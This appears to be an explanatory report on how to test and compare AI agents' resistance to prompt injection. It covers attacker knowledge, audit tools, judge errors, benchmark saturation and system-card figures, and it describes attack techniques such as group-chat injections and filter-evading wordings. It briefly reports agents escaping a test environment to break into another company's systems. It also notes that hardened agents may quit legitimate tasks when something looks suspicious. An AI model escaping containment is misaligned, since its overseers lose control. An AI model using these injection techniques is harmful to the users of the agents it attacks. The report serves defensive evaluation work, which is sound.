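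Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that a defense can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Rejecting every defense that fails a white-box test could leave a company with no protection against the attacks it receives. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case for systems that detect network intrusions. It points out that outsiders normally can't query these systems, let alone see their gradients, and argues that most defenses against gradient-based attacks have large drawbacks there and achieve little.

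A survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry supports part of this view. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked them what outsiders could access. Companies generally let outsiders query a model and see its outputs, or gave them no access at all. Research papers often assumed that outsiders could make more queries, or alter more of the training data, than they actually could. However, all six types of attack in the survey were possible at some companies. The survey left out people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little information about today's agents.

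Even the reported cases can overstate how common such attacks are. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews "real-world" cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. It notes that academics staged some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would want to carry out those attacks for real.

Attackers without access to gradients may still be able to exploit a weakness that testers found with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could try random changes and keep the best, instead of calculating which changes to try. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments on agents, random suggestions worked at least as well as gradient-guided ones. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a flaw because testers used gradients to find it.

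#### What a realistic setting adds

Most of the evidence on real attackers predates AI agents, but simple attacks still work on agents. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran the agent OpenClaw on a real server with working email, chat and web access and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried 169 attacks, mostly from handwritten templates, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model.

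Only 15 attacks went through group chat, but all of them succeeded on every model. On the least vulnerable model, they accounted for about 15 of the 18 successes. Without the chat channels, its success rate would have been about 2%. A team with the model's weights and a simulated inbox could easily have missed this weakness, because it lay in how the agent treated messages from strangers in a shared chat.

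A test can be realistic in this sense even if the testers know everything about the agent, because they can still attack it in the setting where people use it.

### A white-box audit with an outsider's final test

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) describes an automated auditing system that can read the target's source code but can attack only through the channel an attacker would have. The system divides the work between two AI agents. The Analyzer reads the code and looks for a route from something an attacker controls, such as a document, to something dangerous, such as running a command. The Exploiter, which may also read the code, then attacks a running copy of the target through the permitted channel. A separate program decides whether the attack worked.

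In one case, an agent called AutoGPT had a function for downloading code that accepted any secure web address and added the user's GitHub username and access key to it. An attacker who got the agent to use the address of their own server would receive the key. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, opened the relevant file during the same audit but didn't notice the problem.

Liang, Qiu and colleagues tested both systems on 72 publicly known flaws in 12 open-source projects, with GPT-5.1-Codex as the underlying model for both. A direct attack enters through the target's own interface, and an indirect attack enters through outside content that the agent reads.

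| System and information | 59 direct attacks | 13 indirect attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, default budget | 40.7% | 28.2% | 38.4% |
| Codex, with AgentXploit's budget | 48.0% | 38.5% | 46.3% |
| AgentXploit | 59.3% | 59.0% | 59.3% |
| AgentXploit's Exploiter, told what the flaw is | 91.5% | 71.8% | 88.0% |

A larger budget closed more than a third of the gap between Codex and AgentXploit. The last row shows that finding the flaw was harder than exploiting it, which supports giving testers internal bug reports as well as code.

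Testing at runtime filters out false alarms. When Liang, Qiu and colleagues checked all five of the Analyzer's reports on one project, two described the kind of flaw they were looking for, one described a different real problem, and two were wrong. But the runtime test can miss real flaws. In the first full run, the Analyzer found 52 of the 72 known flaws and the Exploiter confirmed 43, so an owner who fixed only the confirmed flaws would have left nine of the real flaws the Analyzer found unfixed.

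The experiment doesn't show how much the source code helped, because both systems had it. Measuring that would require running the same audit without the code. A separate test on AgentDojo, with the older GPT-4.1 as the target, measured how much it helped to see the target's behavior. The Exploiter succeeded 79.2% of the time when it could see the target's responses and tool calls, and 69.1% of the time when it learned only whether each attempt had worked. Replacing its collection of starting texts with a weaker one hurt more, lowering the rate to 49.6%.

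Liang, Qiu and colleagues say their auditor has more access than a typical outside attacker. That is true of a company's private code, but anyone can download and run the 12 projects in this benchmark, so white-box testing of the code is already realistic for open-source agents.

### What laboratories have given outside evaluators

Outside evaluators of the leading AI models have no standard level of access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it.

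| Level | Access to the model | Other information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, perhaps with reasoning traces or a version without safety training | Basic facts, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Some internal values, token probabilities and fine-tuning | Details of the safeguards and the developer's own test methods | A large jump in ability |
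| 3 | Full internal values and gradients | Full test reports and direct access to the safety filters | A release decision that depends on the results |

They call these levels black-box, gray-box and white-box, although their black-box evaluator may read the system prompt and would count as gray-box here.

Government testers received a lot of access in 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) states that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to the company's systems at various stages of development. UK AISI confirms that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that were not public.

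A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon adds that OpenAI gave AISI access to versions of its models without safety training and to its safety monitor's reasoning traces. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and acts for its user. It combined them with a prompt injection in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. Its engineers had at first considered them useless to an attacker, according to CyberScoop.

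These results show that outside testers can find flaws a developer has missed or underrated. They are weaker evidence for giving testers deep access, because no second team looked for the same flaws without it.

Such access is voluntary, and developers can withdraw it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, launched on 1 September 2026 only for approved partners, which did not include AISI. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that AISI may still find problems later, but it missed the period when Anthropic could have changed the safeguards before launch.

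Access can also be narrow after an incident. When OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove anything non-public from their report.

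Most outside evaluators get less access than the government institutes did in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to source code, training data and models' internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. OpenAI has sometimes asked outside assessors to review its own methods and evidence when they couldn't practically run a test themselves. Such a review can expose a badly designed test, but it can't reveal an attack that nobody tried.

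### When a result carries over to another attacker

An owner who can afford only one test will want to know what it implies about other attackers. Suppose two attackers have the same goal, target, abilities and budget, and the second knows everything the first knows and more. Let V(K) be the success rate of the best attack open to someone with knowledge K:

V(K) = max ASR(a), over every attack a that this knowledge makes possible

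The second attacker can ignore the extra knowledge and copy the first, so

V(K₁) ≤ V(K₂)

A target that withstands the best attack by a better-informed attacker also withstands the best attack by a less-informed one.

Nobody can measure V(K) by running attacks, however, because testers try only some of the possibilities. What they measure is

M(K) = max ASR(a), over the attacks that the testers tried

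Apart from chance variation, M(K) can't exceed V(K). This gives

M(K₁) ≤ V(K₁) ≤ V(K₂)

An attack that works for an outsider therefore also works for an insider, but an insider's failure doesn't show that an outsider would fail, because a low M(K₂) puts no upper limit on V(K₂) or V(K₁). In APEX-Harm, for instance, the better-informed attacker had a 0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Terra, while the attacker who knew only the keywords succeeded half the time.

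For each combination of resources, Goyal and colleagues keep the best score from several designs and describe it as a lower bound, because an untried design might do better.

The comparison also fails when each attacker knows something the other doesn't, as with the furniture maker's colleague and supplier. The colleague knows more about the assistant's design, but a result for one of them doesn't guarantee anything about the other. The same is true when one attacker has the weights but not the user's task and another has the task but not the weights.

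Differences between the test copy and the real system cause similar problems. Liang, Qiu and colleagues checked seven successful attacks against ten standard rules for filtering web traffic, and four of the attacks triggered at least one rule. A company that runs such a filter might have blocked those four, even though they worked in the test. Conversely, testing on a copy without group chat would have missed most of the successful attacks on the least vulnerable model in LivePI.

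A security claim is most likely to hold for attackers with different knowledge from the testers when it rests on how the defense works. If the mail system blocks every attempt to send the payroll file, the block applies to every attacker who has to use that system, whatever they know. Someone still has to check the rule for gaps, such as letting through a renamed copy of the file, and this usually requires reading the code or settings. Access is therefore valuable even when it produces no new attacks, because it lets testers check why attacks should fail.

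### Matching access to the purpose

An owner who wants to find and fix flaws should share as much with the testers as they safely can. For the furniture maker, that means the assistant's settings, its logs, the filter's verdicts and any past incidents. Testers should confirm each flaw through a channel that an attacker could use, but the owner should still look into plausible flaws that the testers couldn't confirm. The success rate matters little here, and nobody should quote it as the risk from an ordinary attacker.

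To bound the worst case, testers need full access and the strongest methods available, including every method that has worked for a less-informed attacker. An attacker with full access could achieve at least the highest success rate the testers reach. A low rate is convincing only after a long search by several kinds of attacker, or if testers can directly check the mechanism behind it. If the developer won't share the weights, the report should describe the result as the worst case found without them.

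Estimating likely harm takes the opposite approach. The testers should have only what the attacker in the threat model would have, plus any facts that this attacker could find out given more time. They also need the real setting, with its crowded inbox and its filters. The owner can then estimate the yearly loss by adding up, over all attackers,

attempts per year × chance of success per attempt × loss per success

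Suppose strangers send the furniture maker's manager 600 malicious emails a year, 0.5% of them succeed, and each success costs $1,000. The expected loss is $3,000 a year. If a colleague attacks once in ten years, with a 40% chance of success and a loss of $20,000, the expected loss is $800 a year. A worst-case test would draw attention to the colleague, even though the strangers cause the larger expected loss.

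Such estimates are rough. If none of 100 test emails works, the true success rate could still be around 3%, or 18 successful attacks a year. The number of attempts has to come from incident records, because even testers with full access to the assistant can't tell how often people attack it.

An owner who is testing for more than one purpose can use the same testers by following NIST's advice to run the outside test first. The testers can start by attacking as a stranger would, then receive the facts that a supplier or colleague would know, and finally see the settings and logs.

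## Comparing systems and defenses on equal terms

A company choosing between two assistants, or between two filters for the same assistant, needs more than a success rate for each. It needs a fair comparison, which here means that both sides face the same test conditions. (Whether a system treats different groups of people fairly is a separate subject.)

Attack success rates from different publications are seldom comparable. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 72% of the time against GPT-5 with a defense called the Instruction Hierarchy. Hofer and colleagues never succeeded more than 4.7% of the time against GPT-5. Both figures may be correct, but the attacks and tasks differed, so the gap doesn't show which attack is better or how secure GPT-5 is.

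### Unequal knowledge and effort

Unequal attacker knowledge can reverse a ranking of attacks. In 2023, Suya and colleagues reexamined a new attack on image classifiers that needed 1,242 queries on average, compared with 2,317 for the older Square Attack, but only the new attack used surrogate models. With the same surrogates, the Square Attack needed only 117 queries, so the new attack had ranked higher only because of its surrogates.

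Readers can check whether a results table compares attacks fairly by listing what each attack assumes. If one attack has a surrogate, a copy of the filter or the user's exact request and another doesn't, their results reflect differences in the attacker's resources as well as in the methods. Evaluators can fix this by giving every method everything the best-equipped one has, or by removing the extras from all of them. Every method must also use the same attacker model, since swapping GPT-5-mini for GPT-5 changed TAP's results more than many new methods do.

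Effort is harder to equalize because it can be measured in several units, such as optimization steps or running time. Suya and colleagues criticize the habit of matching transfer attacks by optimization steps, which ignores that one attack's step may take four times as long as another's. When they gave attacks equal running time instead, the faster ones could take more steps, and some reached notably higher success rates. The choice of unit can therefore change which attack performs best.

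The same choice arises with agents. Hofer and colleagues ran four searches per task pair with each method. Four tailored GCG searches took about six hours in total, enough time for ten TAP searches, so matching the methods by time would probably have widened TAP's lead. Matching them by cost might have narrowed it, because TAP also requires paying for GPT-5 to write the injections.

The best unit for a test is whatever the attacker in the threat model would run out of first. For the furniture maker's supplier, that is the number of emails he can risk sending, while for the stranger it is probably money. If the testers don't know which limit comes first, they can plot success against each unit and check whether the ranking changes.

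### One attempt against many

Two identical systems can have very different published rates if one tester allows a single attempt and the other allows fifty. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is 64%. A reader who saw "2%" reported for one product and "64%" for another might not realize that the two were equally secure.

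It is tempting to use the formula to convert one kind of rate into the other, but it assumes that every test case is equally vulnerable. If 5% of cases always fall and the rest never do, the ASR is 5% and so is Success@N, however large N gets. For an attacker who doesn't learn between attempts, the true figure lies somewhere between these extremes:

ASR ≤ Success@N ≤ 1 − (1 − ASR)ᴺ

The gap between the two limits can be large. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% with one attempt and 63% within a hundred. The formula predicts 99% for a hundred. The actual rate was lower evidently because some cases were much harder than others, and extra attempts at those achieved little.

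This also explains an odd result in the experiments by Hofer and colleagues. Against GPT-5, their tailored and general-purpose TAP attacks had almost the same ASR, 4.5% and 4.7%. Yet the tailored attack succeeded at least once on about 14% of the 80 task pairs, and the general-purpose attack on 30%. The ASR is the share of pairs that ever fell multiplied by the success rate within those pairs:

Tailored: 14% × 32% ≈ 4.5%
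General-purpose: 30% × 16% ≈ 4.7%

The tailored attack found fewer weak spots but exploited them more reliably, so it would suit an attacker who knows which task is vulnerable and has one chance. The general-purpose attack would suit an attacker who can try many tasks and needs to succeed on only one.

The 14% and 30% also depend on what counts as an attempt. Hofer and colleagues call them Success@N, with N equal to 4. But four runs per pair with an average success rate of 4.7% could succeed on at most 18.8% of the pairs, even if every success fell on a different pair, so the 30% must come from more runs. Hofer and colleagues ran the injection from each of the four searches six times, so a pair probably counted as a success if any of its 24 runs succeeded. A study that made only four runs per case would then report a lower Success@4 even if its target were no safer.

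A comparison should therefore use the same N and the same definition of an attempt. An attempt could mean rerunning the same injection, writing a new one, or writing a new one after reading the target's reply, and each gives the attacker a different advantage.

### Judges that miscount

Many tests use a language model to judge whether an attack worked. Hofer and colleagues compared the verdicts of their judge, GPT-5-mini, with those of AgentDojo's own checking programs. The judge identified every real success, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful against Qwen3-4B had worked, and only 29.4% of those against GPT-5.

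One reason is that the judge scored only the agent's first response, under instructions to give high scores for partial progress and clear intent. Scoring this way is useful for guiding a search, because an attacker can learn from a near miss, but it is a bad way to count successes.

Hofer and colleagues used the judge only to guide TAP and took their success rates from the programs. Their published error rates show what would have happened otherwise. The share of runs in which the attack really worked is

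true rate = judge's rate × precision / recall

where precision is the share of the judge's "successes" that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that it catches. From the precision, recall and overall accuracy, one can work out both rates for the runs they checked.

| Target | Success rate according to the judge | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 20% | 6% |

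The judge would have overstated how often attacks succeeded against both models and distorted the comparison between them. By its count, attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded about five times as often as attacks on GPT-5, but the real ratio was nearly nine to one.

A comparison can be unfair even if the same judge scores both systems, because the judge's precision falls when real successes are rare. Testers therefore can't measure precision on a weak model and apply the result to a strong one. They need to label a sample of runs from each system by hand, ideally without knowing which system produced each run. If a program can check whether an attack succeeded, such as whether an email was sent or money was transferred, testers should use that program instead of the judge.

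A poor judge can also weaken the attack, because the search spends attempts on injections that only appear to work. If the judge is more accurate on one target than on another, the attack is effectively stronger against the first.

Developers also run into these errors. In its GPT-5.2 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks), OpenAI reported that one version scored worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test. It traced some of the failures to grader mistakes and others to a real decline.

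### One attack counted thousands of times

Red teams, the people or programs that attack a system to test it, often report how many working attacks they found. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment that casts doubt on that number. Researchers at universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

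The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen. At worst, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and in 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. A difference of eight tasks is weak evidence on its own, since chance would produce one that large about 6% or 7% of the time if the two sets of results were independent. But the larger collection also produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups they tried.

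They attribute this to the tools' tendency to reuse a trick once it works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, which introduced RL-Hammer, reports that attacker models found ways to score well on such checks without writing truly different attacks. According to Zorz, changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text was enough.

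The remedy is to sort successes by technique before counting them. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, does this and gives the attack tool an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique. Testers who only want a number can borrow one from ecology, where it measures how many species a habitat effectively has:

D = 1 / Σ qᵢ²

Here qᵢ is the share of successes that use technique i. If ten techniques account for 100 successes each, D is 10. If one technique accounts for 900 of 1,000 successes and ten others for 10 each, D is only 1.2, although the red team found eleven techniques. People will disagree about where one technique ends and another begins, so the report should list the categories it used.

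The same caution applies to a vendor's claim that its system resisted 10,000 attacks. If those attacks are rewordings of five tricks, a rival that resisted 200 varied attacks may have passed the harder test.

### Fixed sets of attacks

One seemingly fair way to compare systems is to send them all the same attacks. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) did this with 34 language models in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. They built ten situations in which an agent might be attacked, each at three levels of difficulty, and ran an online game in which people tried to break the agents. The game produced 194,331 distinct attacks, from which they built a benchmark. The benchmark runs each attack several times because models' answers vary. They found that models were more secure when they reasoned before answering, and that larger models were not reliably more secure than smaller ones.

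A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run and repeat, and it is good for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness. But it measures resistance only to the attacks it contains. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that fixed sets usually leave out the context of the attack and can't adapt to the target. The attacks from their game do reflect context, because people wrote each one for a particular situation, but they still can't change in response to a new model.

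The source of the attacks can also decide how systems rank. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. According to Hofer and colleagues, it produced 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed models. A benchmark of only those 95 attacks would give every closed model a perfect score and the Qwen model the worst possible score. A set of only attacks that worked on one closed model would be biased against that model in the same way. A fairer set contains equal numbers of attacks developed against each system compared.

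Publishing a set of test attacks makes it less useful over time, since developers can train on it. An early version of OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red discovered an attack type the company calls Fake Chain-of-Thought. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is progress against one technique, but much weaker evidence of progress against techniques nobody has discovered yet.

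Fixed and adaptive tests of PIPETTE gave very different results. Ready-made attacks succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts, averaged over AgentDojo. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 cases chosen as hardest to defend. This gap doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone, because the adaptive attackers also had more attempts and faced harder cases.

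Comparing two defenses on equal terms therefore means giving the attacker the same opportunity against each, though the attack texts will usually differ. The testers should start a fresh search for attacks against each defense, with the same attacker, information and budget. They can also report results on a fixed set of attacks, a narrower measure that takes less effort.

### When a low score means little

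A test can't rank systems that all get a perfect score on it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Another system that also scored zero could be several times more or less secure without the test showing it. On a different test, by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, which allows at least a limited comparison with other systems.

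Benchmarks reach this limit quickly. The Hacker News reports that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's latest model at the time, scored above 97% on several of the company's indirect prompt injection benchmarks. TechFeed reports that Gray Swan's current benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had almost reached the maximum score. Testers can recover some of the differences between systems by allowing more attempts or using a stronger attacker until at least one system fails regularly.

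Evaluators can also remove the easy cases, but this changes what the score means. For the jailbreak test in its GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI dropped the questions that all its models, including the old GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. The remaining questions separate the models better, but the results aren't comparable with scores on the full set. Similarly, the researchers in the PIPETTE experiment chose its 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken the unprotected Qwen3-4B on them. The tasks are reasonable for comparing two retrained copies, but a comparison with the unprotected model would be biased against it because they were selected from its failures.

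#### Agents that fail the attacker and the user alike

A weak agent can resist an attack because it can't do what the attacker wants. Hofer and colleagues found that Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, was harder to attack than Qwen3-4B but also completed fewer of its users' tasks. They suspect that some of its apparent resistance came from difficulty using tools. An owner who chose it for security could lose that protection by upgrading to a more capable version.

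Narisetty and colleagues asked each agent directly to carry out the attacker's goal, which helps distinguish agents that resist an attack from those that are unable to do what the attacker wants. Suppose attacks succeed in 20 of 100 cases on one agent and 10 of 100 on another, but the second can achieve the attacker's goal in only 50 of the cases when asked directly. If the successful attacks on the first agent are evenly spread, 10 of them fall within the 50 cases that both agents can do, so the two are equally vulnerable on those cases.

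Defenses can create the same illusion. Zorz notes that agents hardened with standard training methods may learn to quit whenever something looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's work. PIPETTE instead trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. The hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks when not under attack, slightly more than the original model's 61.86%. Every comparison of defenses should report the share of tasks completed both with and without an attack.

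Comparisons also need to account for GPT-5's habit of asking the user a question before acting, because AgentDojo counts an attack as failed if it ends in a question. In one case, the planted text imitated payment instructions on a bill. GPT-5 identified the account number as possibly wrong and asked for confirmation, but it had already included the attacker's details in its plan, which a busy office manager might well approve. To compare an agent that asks with one that doesn't, testers need a simulated user who answers, and they should test with both a careful user and a careless one.

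### What the developers' system cards report

Developers have published far more about prompt injection in 2026 than before, much of it in system cards. The table gives the main figures for recent Anthropic and OpenAI models. The Gray Swan figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the same benchmark, while those for Opus 4.5 come from an earlier test.

| Model | Attack and setting | Attempts | Success rate |
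|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, no safeguards | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker, safeguards on | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Current Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
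| Claude Opus 5 | Current Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect injection | 1, on average | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-Red, indirect injection | 1, on average | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-Red, indirect injection | 1, on average | 2.94% |

Anthropic separates its results by surface, meaning the kind of environment the agent works in. According to VentureBeat's summary, the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 also separates them by number of attempts and by whether safeguards were on. In the graphical interface, the attack success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, a difference that an average over the two surfaces would hide.

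The adaptive attacker used against Opus 4.8 was Gray Swan's Shade tool. For that model's browser tests, Anthropic hired professional red-teamers to attack 129 web environments it had kept out of training, according to VentureBeat. TechFeed reports that the current Gray Swan benchmark, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the American and British government institutes, contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

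Anthropic has published several system cards since its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again reports separate tests for coding, computer use and browsing. It describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark. Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows that the November card for those models also has a section on prompt injection in agents.

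OpenAI's approach has changed more. It tested GPT-5.2 against known prompt injections, according to that model's card, but used GPT-Red to test GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from an August update. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time on Sol, and its indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often. TechRepublic rightly adds that these are rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

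Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not something a company can solve and move on from. This describes Google's general approach and can't substitute for a success rate. In the test that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5, attack success rates on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached as high as 92%, according to The Decoder.

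#### Which of these figures are comparable

The best comparison in the table is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, because both faced the same test with the same number of attempts. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is good evidence that Opus 5 resists those attacks better. Another fairly good comparison comes from Digital Applied (2026), which reports that adaptive attacks on coding succeeded 0.41% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time on Opus 4.8.

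Even one developer's results can be hard to compare when the test changes. Attacks on coding agents running Opus 4.6 never succeeded, but attacks on those running the later Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time. The newer model may have been worse at resisting attacks, but a stronger attacker or a less restricted environment is at least as likely an explanation. Anthropic could find out by running the newer test on Opus 4.6.

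The figures for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are not comparable. Sol's 3.77% is an average per attempt, while Opus 5's 2.0% is the rate within 15 attempts. By the limits given earlier, Sol's rate within 15 attempts could be from 3.8% to 44%, if GPT-Red didn't learn between attempts. Even after an exact conversion, the figures would still come from different attackers and different tasks. GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than a fixed benchmark, which makes OpenAI's models look worse. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which makes those models look better. It is unclear from the published numbers which effect is larger.

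Changing the attacker can also change the ranking of two models from the same developer. In OpenAI's test, Luna was slightly more secure than Terra, but the gap of 0.4 points may be chance. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, Luna was far easier to break, with attacks succeeding within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases, compared with 45.0% for Terra. That gap can't be chance, so a customer who picked Luna for its lower score in the system card could have picked the weaker model.

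Comparison tables in a system card also need careful reading. Anthropic states that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' own results or from public leaderboards, although it ran some tests itself. It also states in each section whether it tested Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards, or Fable 5.1, the public version. Someone who copies a single number from the card can easily miss both facts.

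Shared tests would help more than longer cards. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues is a promising example because staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government institutes co-wrote its paper. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red on an internal copy of the competition's scenarios and reports that it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Since both sides attacked the same model in the same scenarios, this is much better evidence than two rates from separate tests would be. Readers would still need to know that people and GPT-Red had similar numbers of attempts and similar feedback before treating the result as a measure of skill.

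### Two defenses for the office assistant

Suppose the furniture maker can afford one new defense for the manager's assistant and has offers from two vendors. One sells a filter that removes text resembling instructions. The other sells an access rule that lets the assistant open only a supplier's own files while it handles that supplier's email, unless the manager has asked it to compare suppliers. The company is worried about the timber supplier, who wants his rivals' quotes. The numbers that follow are invented.

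The filter's vendor reports an attack success rate of 2%. Its attacker didn't know about the filter and sent one generic injection in each of 200 test cases, succeeding in four. The access rule's vendor reports 15%. Its attacker had read a description of the rule and made up to ten attempts in each of 200 cases, succeeding in 30. On these figures, the filter looks more than seven times as good.

The company's testers run both defenses on the same 200 simulated tasks, with the same attacker model and the same correspondence. They count an attack as successful only if a rival's quote reaches the supplier.

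| What the attacker has | Filter: cases broken | Access rule: cases broken |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the defense, one attempt | 2% | 3% |
| No knowledge of the defense, ten attempts | 12% | 9% |
| Description of the defense, one attempt | 9% | 4% |
| Description of the defense, ten attempts | 46% | 15% |

Both vendors reported their results accurately, but their ranking reverses when the defenses are tested under the same conditions. The difference is four cases to six against the attacker in the filter vendor's test, and could easily be due to chance. But the filter fails three times as often as the other defense against the attacker in the other vendor's test.

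An attacker who knows what the filter looks for can phrase his request as part of an invoice and, with ten attempts, find a wording that passes. The access rule keeps a closed file closed however the request is worded. All 30 successes against the rule came from the 40 tasks in which the manager had asked for a comparison and the rival quotes were already open.

That finding also gives the company a reason to be careful with its own test results. If the manager compared suppliers in half of her tasks instead of a fifth, and the attacks worked as often in those tasks as before, the access rule's failure rate would rise from 15% to about 38%. The filter's 46% might not change much. Before choosing a defense, the company should check how often she actually asks for supplier comparisons.

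The testers also run two controls. Without either defense, ten attempts succeed in 65% of cases, so the attack was strong enough to be a useful test. When nobody is attacking, the assistant completes 90% of its tasks with no defense, 86% with the filter and 84% with the access rule. The rule's slightly lower completion rate is probably worth accepting for protection against the supplier, even though he would risk sending only a few emails and his chance of success would fall between the rows for one attempt and ten. If the company cared only about the stranger's single email, it could choose the filter, which interferes slightly less with the assistant's work.

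### What a test report should state

Someone who wants to repeat a test, or compare it with another, needs the following:

- The exact model version and settings, the tools, and which safeguards were on.
- What the attacker knew about the design, the user's task and the defense, and what feedback came back from practice and live attempts.
- The attack methods and attacker model, and whether the attacker adapted to each defense.
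- The budget in queries, live attempts, time and money, and whether success was still rising when it ran out.
- The number of cases, where they came from, why the testers left any out, and whether the target could have trained on them.
- The attacker's goal, how the testers checked for success, and the judge's error rates on each system if a model did the checking.
- The ASR per attempt, the exposure rate, and Success@N with a definition of an attempt.
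- How many different techniques worked, as well as how many attacks.
- Results for the same attack with the defense off, for the attacker's goal as a direct request, and for the user's own tasks with and without an attack.
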